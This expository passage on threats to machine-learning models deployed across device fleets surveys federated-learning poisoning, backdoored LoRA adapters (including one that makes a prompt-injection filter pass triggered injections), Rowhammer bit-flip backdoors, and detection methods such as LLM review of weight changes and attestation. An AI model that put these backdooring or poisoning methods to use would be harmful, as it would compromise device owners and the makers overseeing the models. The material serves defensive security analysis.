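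Secure aggregation hides every contribution, honest or malicious, from the server and from anyone snooping on the network. A contribution of 50 among many of 0.01 no longer stands out, because masking makes it look as random as the rest. Krum, FLTrust and the median become impractical, since running them on masked contributions would require cryptography with very heavy computation.

RoFL, a system built by Lycklama and colleagues, restores the server's ability to check the size of each contribution. Each participant sends its masked contribution with a zero-knowledge proof that the contribution is within the size cap. The proof reveals nothing else about the contribution. The server discards any contribution whose proof fails and marks the sender as corrupt.

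RoFL also fixes a weakness in secure aggregation, which protects privacy but doesn't ensure that the sum is correct. A malicious participant could send its update with one mask and later report a different mask, and the mismatch would change the sum even if the update were small. RoFL lets the server verify that the masks add up correctly.

The server needs the size of each contribution to set the cap from the median. Participants can report the sizes themselves, since size alone reveals little about anyone's pictures, and the median stays reliable as long as fewer than half of the participants lie.

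Lycklama and colleagues chose the size cap because it was the most useful check they could make efficient enough. A server with RoFL can stop an attacker from replacing the model in a single round. It can also enforce the cap of 1.0 that DOPA got past on CIFAR-10, but it can't efficiently run Krum, which held DOPA to 43 percent.

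## Changing weights on devices already in use, and what prevents it

If the camera maker does all the training itself, a captured camera cannot influence the next version of the detector. An attacker who has worked out a damaging weight change needs another way to write it to the rest of the cameras. They can try to send it through the maker's update channel, offer owners a file to install themselves, or disturb each device's memory until stored bits flip. All the attacks in this section change weights, but the backdoors also need a trigger in the input.

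### The official update channel

A maker can send out a new detector as a complete file or as a difference that each camera adds to its present weights. Sending differences is most useful when models are large. In *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2025), Vinjam and Narukulla, two independent researchers, propose that personal devices download a 140-gigabyte language model once and receive later versions as sparse differences, which list only the weights that changed. They put the saving at 95 percent, so an update would take about 7 gigabytes. The proposed system is not in use.

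A device needs more than the weights to install an update safely. Oesch and colleagues want every device to have an approved manifest that describes the model, the steps that prepare its input, the software and accelerator settings that run it, and the versions the device may accept. The manifest should include the preparation steps because an attacker who changes how a camera crops its pictures can break the detector without changing its weights.

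The camera also has to add a sparse difference to the right weights. If it adds a genuine difference to weights the maker did not expect, it ends up with a model nobody has tested. The manifest should therefore name the version the difference applies to. The camera should also check the result against a hash, a short number computed from the file that changes if even one bit of the file does. One hash is enough for a fleet of exact copies, but if the cameras have adjusted their weights to their own streets, each ends up with a different result, and the maker can't list the right hashes in advance.

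#### Signatures, version numbers and credentials

The maker's signature keeps out weights made by the attacker, because a captured camera contains the key for checking signatures but not the key for creating them.

However, signatures on old versions can remain valid. Suppose version 4 of the detector failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and version 5 fixed this. An attacker who captures a camera that still runs version 4 has a genuine, signed copy of the flawed model and could try to install it on cameras running version 5. Rollback protection prevents this by having each camera record the newest version it has installed and reject anything older.

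Giving each camera its own credentials for the maker's server limits what an attacker can do with secrets found on a captured one. The attacker can pose only as that camera, rather than as any camera in the fleet, and the maker can block it without disturbing the others. Oesch and colleagues add that no device in the field should be able to sign releases for the fleet. They also warn that giving devices different models cannot make up for a shared key or a shared programming error.

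These checks verify where a model came from but don't test how it behaves. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a hash supplied with a malicious file will match that file. A maker can also unknowingly sign a backdoored model if someone has poisoned the training data or the federated learning, or if a supplier delivered bad weights.

#### Apple's updatable models

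Models on the same Apple phone can have different levels of protection. Agyemang and colleagues describe three ways models reach the device. Some are part of the sealed system software and change only when the whole system does. Apple delivers others separately so that it can compare variants. The device downloads a third group on demand and stores it outside the sealed area. They assumed that Apple's deliveries were genuine and did not try to intercept them, so their results concern what can happen to a model once it is on the device.

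The seal covers the system files as a whole, and the device checks the seal at startup. Agyemang and colleagues found no further check when an app loads a model. On a virtual iPhone whose protections they had disabled, they changed 16 bytes in a small model that helps decide how to present suggestions. The change flipped the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs and produced a tie on the eighth. Restarting the device restored the original answers.

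An attacker with full administrative rights on an otherwise normal iPhone could not have made this change, because the sealed files would still have been read-only. An attacker who also controls how the device starts could make it, and Agyemang and colleagues think such an attacker could make it permanent. Apple ships many identical model files on different products, so an altered file would work on every product that uses the original. But the attacker would need this unusual degree of control over every device, and reading the model on one phone doesn't provide it.

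Personalisation makes tampering harder to detect, because a model that learns from its owner is supposed to change after it leaves the maker. Once it has changed, a signature on the original file no longer matches, and the file alone doesn't show whether the device or an intruder changed the weights. Eleven of the 1,137 model files and bundles in the study are marked to allow further training on the device. They are copies of three models, which predict how to group suggestions, how much bandwidth a video stream will have and whether the user will engage with a widget.

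This is a weakness in the design more than a demonstrated attack on personalised models. The normal training process never writes to the copies that Apple ships, and when Agyemang and colleagues corrupted the folders that describe the trainable layers, the models' answers stayed the same. They recommend checking a hash of each model file when an app loads it, which would have caught all their edits. They also recommend signing models to protect the updatable ones.

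For a personalised model, something on the phone would have to approve the new weights after each round of training. Oesch and colleagues discuss a similar problem with devices designed to rearrange their weights every time they start. They propose approving the original model and the code that changes it, instead of the rearranged weights. The same approach could work for personalisation, but it would show only that the approved training code ran. If someone had fed that code misleading examples, the resulting weights would still pass.

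### Adapters and models that users install themselves

An attacker doesn't need to forge a signature if the device's owner willingly installs the malicious weights. People who run language models on their own computers often download adapters for them from public websites. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats adapter distribution as a separate kind of attacker access. The attacker publishes a backdoored adapter for others to download and combine with their model, without controlling anyone's training process.

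The attacker can get the base model from one captured device if it comes only inside a product, and doesn't need to capture a device if the model is public. One adapter file can then work for everyone who uses that version of the base model, because the adapter contains its own weights and the base is the same for all users. The attacker depends on people choosing the file and on the trigger later reaching their devices.

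#### How little poisoned data an adapter needs

Lelle (2026) tested this in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* with an adapter meant to improve security. The adapter turns Qwen 2.5, a public language model, into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts written to make a language model disobey its instructions. The attacker wants the filter to label an injection harmless whenever the injection begins with a reference to a particular internet standard. The attacker can't alter the base model, whose hash users can check, but that check doesn't cover the adapter.

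Lelle added poisoned examples to 546 clean ones and trained an adapter on the mixture. With 10 poisoned examples, the version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights hardly learned the backdoor. With 15, the backdoor worked 31 percent of the time on average, with 20 it worked 73 percent of the time, and with 25 it worked every time. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed at about 95 percent. The larger version, with 7 billion weights, needed fewer poisoned examples. With five, the backdoor worked 58 percent of the time, and with 15 it almost always worked.

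Besides the exact phrase, references to other standards in the same series triggered the backdoor 96 percent of the time, but similar references to standards from other organisations did so only 17 percent of the time. In an adapter for Llama 3.2, the trigger was instead the word "per" at the start of the phrase. A defender who tests likely triggers therefore can't assume that testing one citation covers all citations, or that two models trained on the same poisoned examples have learned the same trigger.

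#### Detecting a backdoored adapter

Lelle's behavioural test puts a range of phrases in front of harmful texts and counts how often the filter lets the texts through. It measures whether any phrase works unusually well and whether the overall success rate is high. In a set of 34 adapters, the test separated backdoored from clean ones perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it still caught 83 to 87 percent of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms. It did worse with a different trigger, made of ordinary English words, that none of the standard test phrases resembled, and one of its two measures failed completely.

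A second test measures how unevenly the adapter's weight changes are spread over the parts of the network, without running the adapter. This test was also perfect on the small Qwen model, but its score fell to 0.65 on the larger one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Differences between training runs had become larger than the differences the backdoor caused. The behavioural test also worked on the larger model with the same threshold, so it is more useful for someone who has to check adapters for many base models.

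An attacker can also publish a complete model with the backdoor built into its ordinary weights, which leaves no separate part to inspect or remove. In five and a half minutes, Tanveer changed roughly 5,600 of a public model's 2.8 billion weights, about 0.0002 percent, so that it produced a chosen word in response to a trigger. On eight test prompts, the altered model always had the same most likely next word as the original. Eight prompts is a very small test, and making a model produce a word is much less than taking over a computer. An altered version of GPT-2, a much smaller model, differed far more from its original.

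Tanveer's scanner doesn't need the original model for comparison. It labeled four of five backdoored files backdoored and the fifth suspicious. It also labeled all 17 clean files suspicious, so a website could not use it to approve uploads, though it can help an investigator decide where to look first.

#### Asking a language model to review the weights

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (November 2026), Bulut studied a team that has a model it trusts and receives an update from a supplier, with a short description of what the update should do. The team can compare the weights before and after the update, which someone scanning an unknown file cannot do.

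Bulut fine-tuned a small language model to write code. In the backdoored versions, a project name in the request made the generated code contact a different web address from the one the user had asked for. A script calculated which words the weight change affected most and listed them on a single page. For one backdoored update, the page showed that where the model was about to end a web address with "test", the update made "invalid" more likely. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, read this page and the brief and estimated the probability that the update did something harmful that the brief did not cover.

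Bulut also gave the same reviewer a page of results from running the two models. Each model received six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and a script listed the words that the update had made at least twice as likely. None of the tasks contained the trigger.

| What the reviewer read | Backdoored full updates flagged | Clean full updates flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
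| Summary of the weight change | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 0 of 48 |
| Summary of changed outputs | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 | 41 of 48 |

The reviewer described the change correctly in all 40 backdoored updates that it flagged from the weights. It also seems to have relied on the right evidence, the lines that showed the changed address. When Bulut removed those lines, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, but when Bulut removed the same number of other lines, it flagged 41. When the brief said the new address was intended, the reviewer flagged only one.

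The language model itself may not have added much to the method, which relied mostly on turning millions of weight changes into a readable page. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also caught 40 of the 47, but it raised 26 false alarms on the clean updates, compared with the language model's 7. On a combined score over several kinds of update, the language model got 92.8 percent and the script 88.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

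The failure on adapters has a fairly clear cause. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention layers, so the half of the page that came from another part of the network was empty. Lelle's adapters changed both parts, and the signs of the backdoor were strongest in the part that Bulut's left unchanged. A method that works on full updates may therefore miss adapters completely, though the result doesn't rule out detecting a backdoored adapter from its weights.

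The method's success also depended heavily on the kind of backdoor. The reviewer examined the weights and caught 6 of 15 updates that added an extra web request, but none of the 12 that changed one character of an address. Bulut did not test an attacker who knows the method, but such an attacker could start with the kinds of change it missed.

False alarms matter too if backdoors are rare. If one update in a thousand had the backdoor the method was designed to detect, reviewing the weight summaries would, at the measured rates, produce about 26 false alarms for every backdoor it found. That may be acceptable for a camera maker that receives a few updates a year from a supplier, but not for a website that hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters.

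Li and colleagues compared attacks and defences used before, during and after fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. For instance, cleaning the training data does not protect against an adapter added later. They also found that some weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on older models had much less effect on newer ones, so a published attack may no longer work.

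### Flipping stored bits in memory

The remaining route is to flip bits in memory, which doesn't require anyone to accept a file. When a program repeatedly reads certain rows of a memory chip, nearby cells can lose their charge, which flips bits that the program has no permission to change. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program without special rights alter the weights of a network that another program is running on the same machine.

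An attacker can use a captured device to learn which weights matter, and these are the same in every exact copy of the model. But which bits will flip depends on tiny manufacturing differences between memory chips, even chips of the same type, so the attacker also has to study the memory of each device they attack.

#### Fitting a backdoor to the memory chip

*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation on three 8-gigabyte memory modules from different manufacturers. Bits flipped reliably in 7 percent of the pages (small blocks of memory) on one module, 37 percent on another and 61 percent on the third.

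In earlier attacks, the attacker chose which bits to flip based only on the model. Trying to flip those bits in real memory usually flips others too, which can ruin the backdoor or the model. ROBBIN first records which bits flip in the target's memory, then builds a backdoor from those flips. The table compares it with OneFlip, an earlier attack that aims to change a single bit, on an image classifier that was 93 percent accurate before the attack.

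| Memory module | OneFlip: backdoor success | OneFlip: ordinary accuracy | ROBBIN: backdoor success | ROBBIN: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77.3% | 75.2% | above 90% | above 85% |
| B | 85.6% | 52.5% | above 90% | above 85% |
| C | 70.1% | 66.7% | above 90% | above 85% |

These results show that one device gives an attacker incomplete knowledge of the others. The model was the same in all three rows, but OneFlip reduced its ordinary accuracy by 18 to 41 percentage points, depending on the memory. ROBBIN avoids this problem by studying each memory module. Roy and colleagues treat that as a one-time task, which is reasonable for an attack on a single server that runs for months. For the fleet of door cameras, the attacker would have to repeat it up to 100,000 times.

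The altered weights exist only in working memory, so the backdoor disappears when the device reloads the model from storage. An inspector who examines a freshly loaded copy will find nothing wrong.

Roy and colleagues also tested a defence that keeps the model out of pages with known weak bits. On module B, this restored the accuracy of a small classifier to about 91 percent. It cut the backdoor's success rate from 95 to 62 percent for a compressed version of the model and from 90 to 49 percent for the uncompressed version. The defence uses up memory, especially on modules with many weak pages.

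The trigger achieves the remaining 62 and 49 percent on a model with no flipped bits. As with DOPA, the trigger is partly an adversarial example, so the bit flips account for less than half of the success rate on this classifier.

#### Reaching a model on the graphics processor

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended the attack to computers whose main and graphics processors share memory. The graphics processor runs the network, but the attacker's program needs access only to the main processor. The attacker must know the model and the software that runs it, have studied the device's memory, and pause the victim program at two precise moments while the model is loading.

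Wang and colleagues tried this with three image classifiers, each in a compressed and an uncompressed version. On average, the backdoor worked 88.9 percent of the time, and the classifiers labeled 86.3 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. All the tests ran on one type of Intel desktop computer.

The program detected the attack by computing a hash of the weights in memory just before using the model and comparing it with the correct hash. This took 2.4 milliseconds for the smallest compressed model and about a fifth of a second for the largest. Checking once, after loading, is enough against BridgeHammer because the bits have already flipped by then. ROBBIN can flip bits while the model is in use, so a device would have to repeat the check to detect it.

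#### Damage without knowing the weights

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, late 2026) shows that an attacker who only wants to break the model needs much less information. Compressed networks usually keep a small share of their numbers at high precision, and random bit flips in these numbers do far more harm than flips elsewhere. In one image classifier, a single random flip among the high-precision numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median effect of a flip in the ordinary weights was zero.

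An attacker using CoarseHammer needs to know the model's architecture but not the value of any weight, and still needs a record of which bits can flip in the target's memory. The attack can use almost any flip among the high-precision numbers, so it can succeed on memory where very few bits are weak. In simulations with one weak bit in every hundred million, it reduced models to random guessing in up to 84 percent of runs, while three earlier attacks never did.

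On a real server, CoarseHammer reduced the median accuracy of all ten models it attacked, including four language models, to within about two percentage points of random guessing. One image classifier's accuracy fell from 96.1 to 13.4 percent.

| | ROBBIN | BridgeHammer | CoarseHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Architecture and weights | Architecture and weights | Architecture only |
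| Knowledge of the target's memory | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Result | Backdoor | Backdoor | Model reduced to guessing |
| Tested on | Three memory modules in a desktop computer | One desktop platform | One server |

CoarseHammer also works on models that keep learning. When Abumandour and colleagues fine-tuned six image classifiers during the attack, four fell to random guessing in every run, and the other two in 92 and 44 percent of runs. Local differences in the weights give little protection against this attack because the fragile numbers stay fragile whatever their values are. But because the attack is so simple, the attacker lacks control over the result, and a detector that suddenly answers at random is easy to notice.

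The captured device matters less with CoarseHammer because the attacker doesn't need the weights stored on it. They still need to run a program on every device they attack. Many phones and shared servers run programs from many sources, but a door camera normally runs only its maker's software. All three studies used the memory of desktop computers or servers. Small boards such as Nvidia's Jetson are closer to what a camera contains, but Wang and colleagues leave them to future work.

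### Detecting a changed model and repairing the fleet

Since each of these barriers can fail, the maker also needs to notice when a camera is running the wrong model. Oesch and colleagues recommend combining evidence from the device with tests of how it behaves.

#### Attestation

A server can require attestation before it sends a device a new model or the key to decrypt it. Attestation is only as reliable as the part of the device that produces it. If an ordinary app on a camera reports the model's hash, an intruder who controls the app can make it report the correct hash for an altered model. Tying the attestation to protected hardware makes this harder.

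Even genuine attestation evidence covers only a single moment, and perhaps only one part of the device. A camera can prove that the correct model is in storage while its processor uses a copy in memory with flipped bits, as in ROBBIN. Measuring the main processor also doesn't check a separate chip that runs the network. An attestation system for the door cameras would need to measure the copy of the weights in use, and do so repeatedly.

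#### Test inputs with known answers

The maker can also send each camera test pictures and investigate any camera whose outputs differ from the unmodified model's. This would expose CoarseHammer almost immediately. Backdoors are harder to find, but they often also change the outputs for a few ordinary pictures.

How many pictures the maker needs depends on how clean the attack is. In the BridgeHammer experiments, the backdoor lowered one classifier's accuracy from 91.3 to 85.0 percent, so at least 6.3 percent of its answers must have changed. With 50 randomly chosen test pictures, the chance of seeing at least one changed answer is

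1 − (1 − 0.063)^50 ≈ 0.96.

Another classifier's accuracy fell only from 92.0 to 91.5 percent. If the attack changed only as many answers as this drop requires, 50 pictures would reveal it 22 percent of the time, and the maker would need about 600 to reach 95 percent. Testing would reveal a backdoor that changed no ordinary answers only if a test picture happened to contain the trigger.

An attacker who controls the camera's software may also recognise the test pictures and return the expected answers. They can compute those answers for any picture because they have captured a copy of the correct model. Oesch and colleagues think test inputs matter most for backdoors that arrive through the official channel. Attestation can't detect these, because the camera is running exactly the model the maker approved.

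#### Quarantine and recovery

A maker that finds a suspicious camera can quarantine it by cutting it off from the fleet or switching off its detector. If the suspicion is wrong, the quarantine does the same harm as an attack that disables the camera. In a fleet of 100,000, a daily check that wrongly flagged one healthy camera in a thousand would disable 100 working cameras every day. The consequences are worse for some of the devices that Oesch and colleagues consider, such as drones and heart monitors. An attacker may also trigger an alarm deliberately to make a device shut down at a critical moment.

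The response therefore has to depend on what the device does. A suspect door camera could keep recording and warn its owner that its alerts may be unreliable. Devices that are often offline need rules for what they may do while nobody can check them, since a lost connection is not in itself a sign of an attack. Oesch and colleagues list these rules among the unsolved problems, along with how a repaired device can regain trust.

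The repair also depends on how the weights changed. Reloading the model from storage removes flipped bits from memory, although the attacker can flip them again if their program is still running. A malicious adapter stays until someone removes it. If the maker has signed a bad model, reloading loads the same model again, and rollback protection stops the cameras from returning to the previous version. The maker then has to release the old weights under a new version number, and cameras that are offline will keep the bad model until they reconnect.

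The maker can revoke the captured camera's credentials, which cuts it off from future updates and keys. But the attacker still has the copied weights and can use them to prepare attacks on the other cameras for as long as those cameras run the same weights.

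## What access to more devices adds

An attacker can buy ten door cameras instead of one. Whether the other nine help depends on how the attacker uses them, and discussions of multi-device attackers often treat three abilities as one. Reading several models gives the attacker more examples of the weights in the fleet. Controlling several devices lets them send more contributions to shared training. Overhearing other devices' traffic may show them what honest participants contribute. An attacker can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone with ten cameras on a workbench can read all ten models but can't overhear traffic from the cameras on other people's doors.

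### Reading several models

More captured models can help an attacker craft a change to the weights or to the input, but not deliver it.

If the cameras are exact copies, a second one gives an attacker no new information, because it holds the same file as the first. An attacker who has to measure the weights through radio emissions might save time by spreading the work over several cameras, but would end up with the same weights.

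If the cameras differ, each one is another sample from the fleet. Take the earlier example in which an attack works once a certain weight reaches 1.0. Suppose this weight is 0.5 on the captured camera and varies across the fleet in a bell curve around 0.5. The attacker adds 0.6, slightly more than their own camera needs. How many cameras this reaches depends on how much they vary:

| Standard deviation of the weight across the fleet | Cameras on which the attack works | Most that reading more cameras could add |
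|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact copies) | 100% | 0 points |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2 points |
| 0.1 | 84% | 16 points |
| 0.3 | 63% | 37 points |

Now suppose the attacker reads k cameras, picked at random, and adds just enough for the attack to work on all of them. On average, it will then work on

k / (k + 1)

of the remaining cameras. To see why, line up the k captured cameras and one other in order of how large a push they need. The other camera is equally likely to be anywhere in the line, and the attack fails on it only if it needs the largest push of all. This holds for any pattern of variation, as long as no two cameras need exactly the same push. One captured camera gives 50 percent, four give 80 percent and 19 give 95 percent. The second camera adds 17 percentage points, but the twentieth adds only a quarter of a point.

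A real network has millions of weights, and a change that works on one camera may fail on another even if the attacker makes it larger. The attacker would instead search for a single change with a low average loss over all the captured models. DOPA searches for a trigger the same way, but its attacker generates the variants from one device's model. Real variants should represent the fleet better, because generated ones may differ from the original in ways that the fleet's models don't.

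Several copies also help the attacker separate the common weights from the local differences. If the differences are independent and average to zero, the mean of 25 copies is typically five times closer to the common weights than a single copy. This matters most when a maker has varied the models on purpose, which the section "Making each device's model different" covers.

### Controlling several participants

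In shared training, each extra device gives the attacker a larger share of the average that changes everyone's weights. If the server caps the size of each contribution at B, m malicious participants out of n can move the shared model by up to m × B/n in a round. In the earlier example, the attacker needed 500 contributions to plant a backdoor under a cap. Ten devices could send them in 50 rounds if they took part in every round. Without a cap, one device could replace the model in a single round, so the other nine would add little.

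In a large fleet, the attacker also has to wait for the server to pick their devices. If it picks 100 of the 100,000 cameras at random each round, the chance that it picks at least one of the attacker's is 0.1 percent if they control one camera, about 10 percent with 100, 63 percent with 1,000 and 95 percent with 3,000. A camera receives the latest training version only when the server picks it, so the wait limits what the attacker knows as well as what they can send.

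Four questions help to place an attacker on shared training:

| | One camera in 100,000 | Several thousand cameras |
|---|---|---|
| **Collusion:** can malicious participants work together? | No | Yes, within a round or by passing on what they saw in earlier rounds |
| **Participation rate:** how often do they contribute? | About once in 1,000 rounds | In most or all rounds |
| **Model inspection:** which weights can they read? | An old training version, or the one the maker has released | The current training version in most rounds |
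| **Adaptability:** can they adjust the attack as training goes on? | Hardly, because they rarely get a second turn | Yes, from round to round |

A single participant has much more power in a small system. If ten hospitals train a model together, each takes part in every round and supplies a tenth of the average. An attacker would need about 10,000 door cameras to have the same share of each round. Experiments with one malicious participant out of ten apply to a single-device attacker in a small federation, but not in a fleet of consumer products.

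An attacker with several devices can also coordinate them. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a distributed backdoor attack in which the attacker splits a trigger into pieces. Each malicious participant trains the model on a different piece, and the attacker later shows the model the whole trigger. An attacker with only one participant would have to put the whole backdoor into that participant's contributions.

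#### What real devices cost

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that most research assumes far too many malicious participants. Published attacks often need up to a quarter of participants to be malicious. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 per device, the phones alone would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to break into them, avoid detection and keep the attack working as the app changes, and a team able to do all this might choose to steal bank logins instead.

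They think a realistic attacker could take over at most 0.01 percent of participants, or 0.1 percent if the attacker only feeds the devices misleading data. In the camera fleet, those limits would be ten cameras and 100 cameras. Feeding a camera misleading data requires no break-in, because its owner could report false alerts whenever someone in a yellow hat walks up.

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. With plain averaging and 0.01 percent of participants under the attacker's full control, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4 to 73.4 percent on handwritten characters. They call plain averaging highly robust, which seems generous given the ten-point loss on handwritten characters. Their case for simple defences is stronger, because with a size cap or a similar measure, attackers with even 1 percent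 of participants reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent in most tests. These results don't cover backdoors, which need to change much less of what the model does.

#### Fake participants

An attacker could fake extra devices instead of obtaining real ones. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a Sybil attack as one in which a single attacker or a small group creates many colluding identities. One computer might pose as 1,000 cameras, and a server that treated each identity as a separate device would accept 1,000 contributions from it.

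Whether this works depends on what a participant needs to join. Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026), in *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, tested this with small computers standing in for drones. They gave an impostor the credentials of one of five genuine participants. The server rejected the impostor while the genuine device was connected. After they forced that device off the network, the server accepted the impostor within about a minute and used its contributions in two rounds. So the credentials from one captured device gave the attacker one place in the training, and only while the real device was disconnected.

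A server with weaker checks would be more vulnerable. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a company whose system lets in millions of fake accounts should fix its attestation before using federated learning.

Using many fake participants can also make an attack easier to detect. FoolsGold, a defence against Sybil attacks, reduces the influence of contributions that resemble one another too closely. It does little against an attacker with a single device, because no other device is submitting similar malicious contributions.

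### Hiding within normal variation

Many defences discard contributions that lie far from the rest, but an attacker who knows how much honest contributions vary can stay within that range.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack on this idea. The malicious participants first train honestly on their own data and compare results. For each weight, they calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the values they got. Then they all send

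μ + z × σ,

with z large enough to do damage but small enough to look normal.

Suppose 24 of 50 participants are malicious and the server takes the median of each weight. The attackers need a majority of 26, so two honest participants must happen to have values higher than the attackers' value. Two is 7.7 percent of the 26 honest participants, and 7.7 percent of a bell curve lies more than about 1.43 standard deviations above the mean, so an attack value just below that point should often be the median. Baruch and colleagues get 1.75 in the same example because they divide by all 50 participants, while the formula Zhang, Liu and colleagues give for this attack counts only the honest ones.

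The table shows two tests on CIFAR-10. In one, a fifth of the participants tried to ruin the model by shifting every weight by one standard deviation. In the other, 12 of 51 participants planted a backdoor with shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations. Bulyan is a defence that combines Krum with a trimmed mean.

| How the server combines contributions | Relative loss of accuracy, first test | Backdoor success, second test |
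|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

The plain average did best because it dilutes the shift. If a fifth of the participants move a weight by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation. But a server can't rely on the plain average, because model replacement defeats it with a single contribution. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could assign one participant to attack the plain average and use the others for the subtle attack.

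The extra devices help the attacker in two ways here. They let the attacker outvote honest participants when the server uses the median, and they provide the sample from which the attacker estimates the normal range. One device yields only one value for each weight, so the attacker can't estimate the spread from it. Against Krum, the attacker needs the extra devices only for the estimate, because Krum adopts a single contribution, which one malicious participant can supply. One participant might therefore be enough against Krum if the attacker could learn the normal range in some other way.

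The estimate would be harder to make in a real fleet. Baruch and colleagues split the training pictures evenly and at random, so a few participants were representative of the whole group. Ten cameras bought by one person and kept in one building would be a poor sample of the cameras in 100,000 homes.

### Overhearing what others send

An attacker who could read honest contributions on their way to the server would know their mean and spread without controlling any more devices. *Graph Representation-Based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) assumes such an attacker, who eavesdrops on the wireless links over which participants exchange adapters to train a shared language model.

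In the attack, called GRMP, the attacker tries to imitate both the size of honest contributions and the relations between their weights. The attacker records which adapter weights tend to change together as a graph, in which each weight is a point and the links show how closely two weights are related. They train a small neural network to reproduce the graph and use its output to build a contribution with similar relations. They then adjust this contribution to increase the shared model's errors, while keeping it about as far from the combined update as honest contributions are.

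GRMP lowered accuracy much more than the method from *A Little Is Enough* when the models sorted news articles into four topics. DistilBERT, a small language model, averaged 81.7 percent accuracy under GRMP, compared with 89.5 percent under the older attack and about 92 percent without an attack. Pythia, a somewhat larger model, normally reached 89.4 percent, but under GRMP its accuracy fell sharply and then swung between 25 and 70 percent.

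A successor, AugMP, also keeps the direction of the malicious contribution similar to that of honest contributions. In *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) report that it lowered accuracy on the news task by about 10 points for DistilBERT, 26 for Pythia and 6 for Qwen2.5, the largest of the three models. On a second task with ten topics, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by about 11 points.

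It is hard to tell how much the overhearing contributed, because the attacker in both studies also controlled two of the seven participants, or 29 percent of every round. The evidence that the attacks are hard to detect is that the malicious contributions had similar distances and directions to the honest ones. This doesn't show whether a server could detect them by testing each contribution on labelled articles.

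The assumption that an attacker can overhear the contributions is also doubtful. Anyone in range can receive radio signals, but they can't read encrypted data without a way to decrypt it, and neither threat model includes one. In experiments by Sabo and colleagues, the devices first sent contributions unencrypted, and the researchers could decode the weights of a whole layer from the network traffic. After they turned on TLS, the encryption that secure websites use, they could no longer do this without the connection's keys.

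Each TLS connection has its own keys, so the keys on a captured camera won't decrypt what other cameras send. To read that traffic, the attacker would need a fleet that doesn't encrypt it, or access to the place where the maker decrypts it. A dishonest employee could provide that access, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* lists collusion between a participant and the server as a separate type of attack. With secure aggregation, even that employee would see only masked contributions.

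Encryption does not stop an attacker from disrupting the connections. Sabo and colleagues forged the Wi-Fi messages that tell a device to disconnect, on a network that didn't check where such messages came from. They forced out between two and eight of ten participants over four rounds. Final accuracy fell from 57.0 to 49.8 percent when all participants had similar data, and from 55.4 to 39.6 percent when their data differed greatly.

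Disconnecting honest participants would also give a malicious one more influence. With four of ten participants gone, each remaining one supplies a sixth of the average instead of a tenth. Sabo and colleagues did not test this. The attacker has to be within radio range, so this attack is a more plausible threat to a group of drones than to cameras spread over a country.

### Infected devices that never communicate

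Coordinating many devices creates traffic that a firewall may detect, and defenders can stop the attack if they find the machine that gives the orders. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) ask whether the devices need to coordinate at all. They consider malicious software that infects many phones and acts independently on each. It has access only to the phone's own training data, the training program and the shared models that the server sends out, and has no information about the server's defence.

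XFED aims to make the shared model inaccurate in general, so it needs no trigger. Each infected device first trains honestly, which gives it a set of weights φ. In the stronger of two versions, it then sends

φ − μ × φ/‖φ‖ = (1 − μ/‖φ‖) × φ,

where ‖φ‖ is the length of φ, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The malicious contribution is thus the honest result with every weight shrunk by the same proportion. If a network had only two weights, 3 and 4, the length would be 5, and μ = 0.5 would turn them into 2.7 and 3.6.

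All devices start the round from the same shared weights, so their honest results are similar. The infected devices therefore push in nearly the same direction without communicating.

The hard part is choosing μ, which sets how far the contribution departs from the honest one. In *A Little Is Enough*, the attackers estimated the normal range of contributions by comparing several devices. XFED estimates it on one device by recording how much the shared model changes between rounds. It sets μ using the typical change in each weight plus an allowance for how much the changes vary. The reasoning is that each change in the shared model combines the contributions the server accepted, so the size of these changes reflects how far an accepted contribution can stray.

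The attack works best if the device sees every version of the shared network. Mouri and colleagues assume that it does. But if a large system picks only 1 percent of devices each time, an infected phone would see about one version in 100, giving the attacker much less information.

The table shows how much XFED reduced accuracy on handwritten digits when 20 of 100 participants were infected. For comparison, the last column gives the reduction caused by the method in *A Little Is Enough*, whose attackers could share information.

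| How the server combines contributions | Accuracy without attack | Points lost to XFED | Points lost to *A Little Is Enough* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0% | 81.4 | 5.0 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 6.9 |
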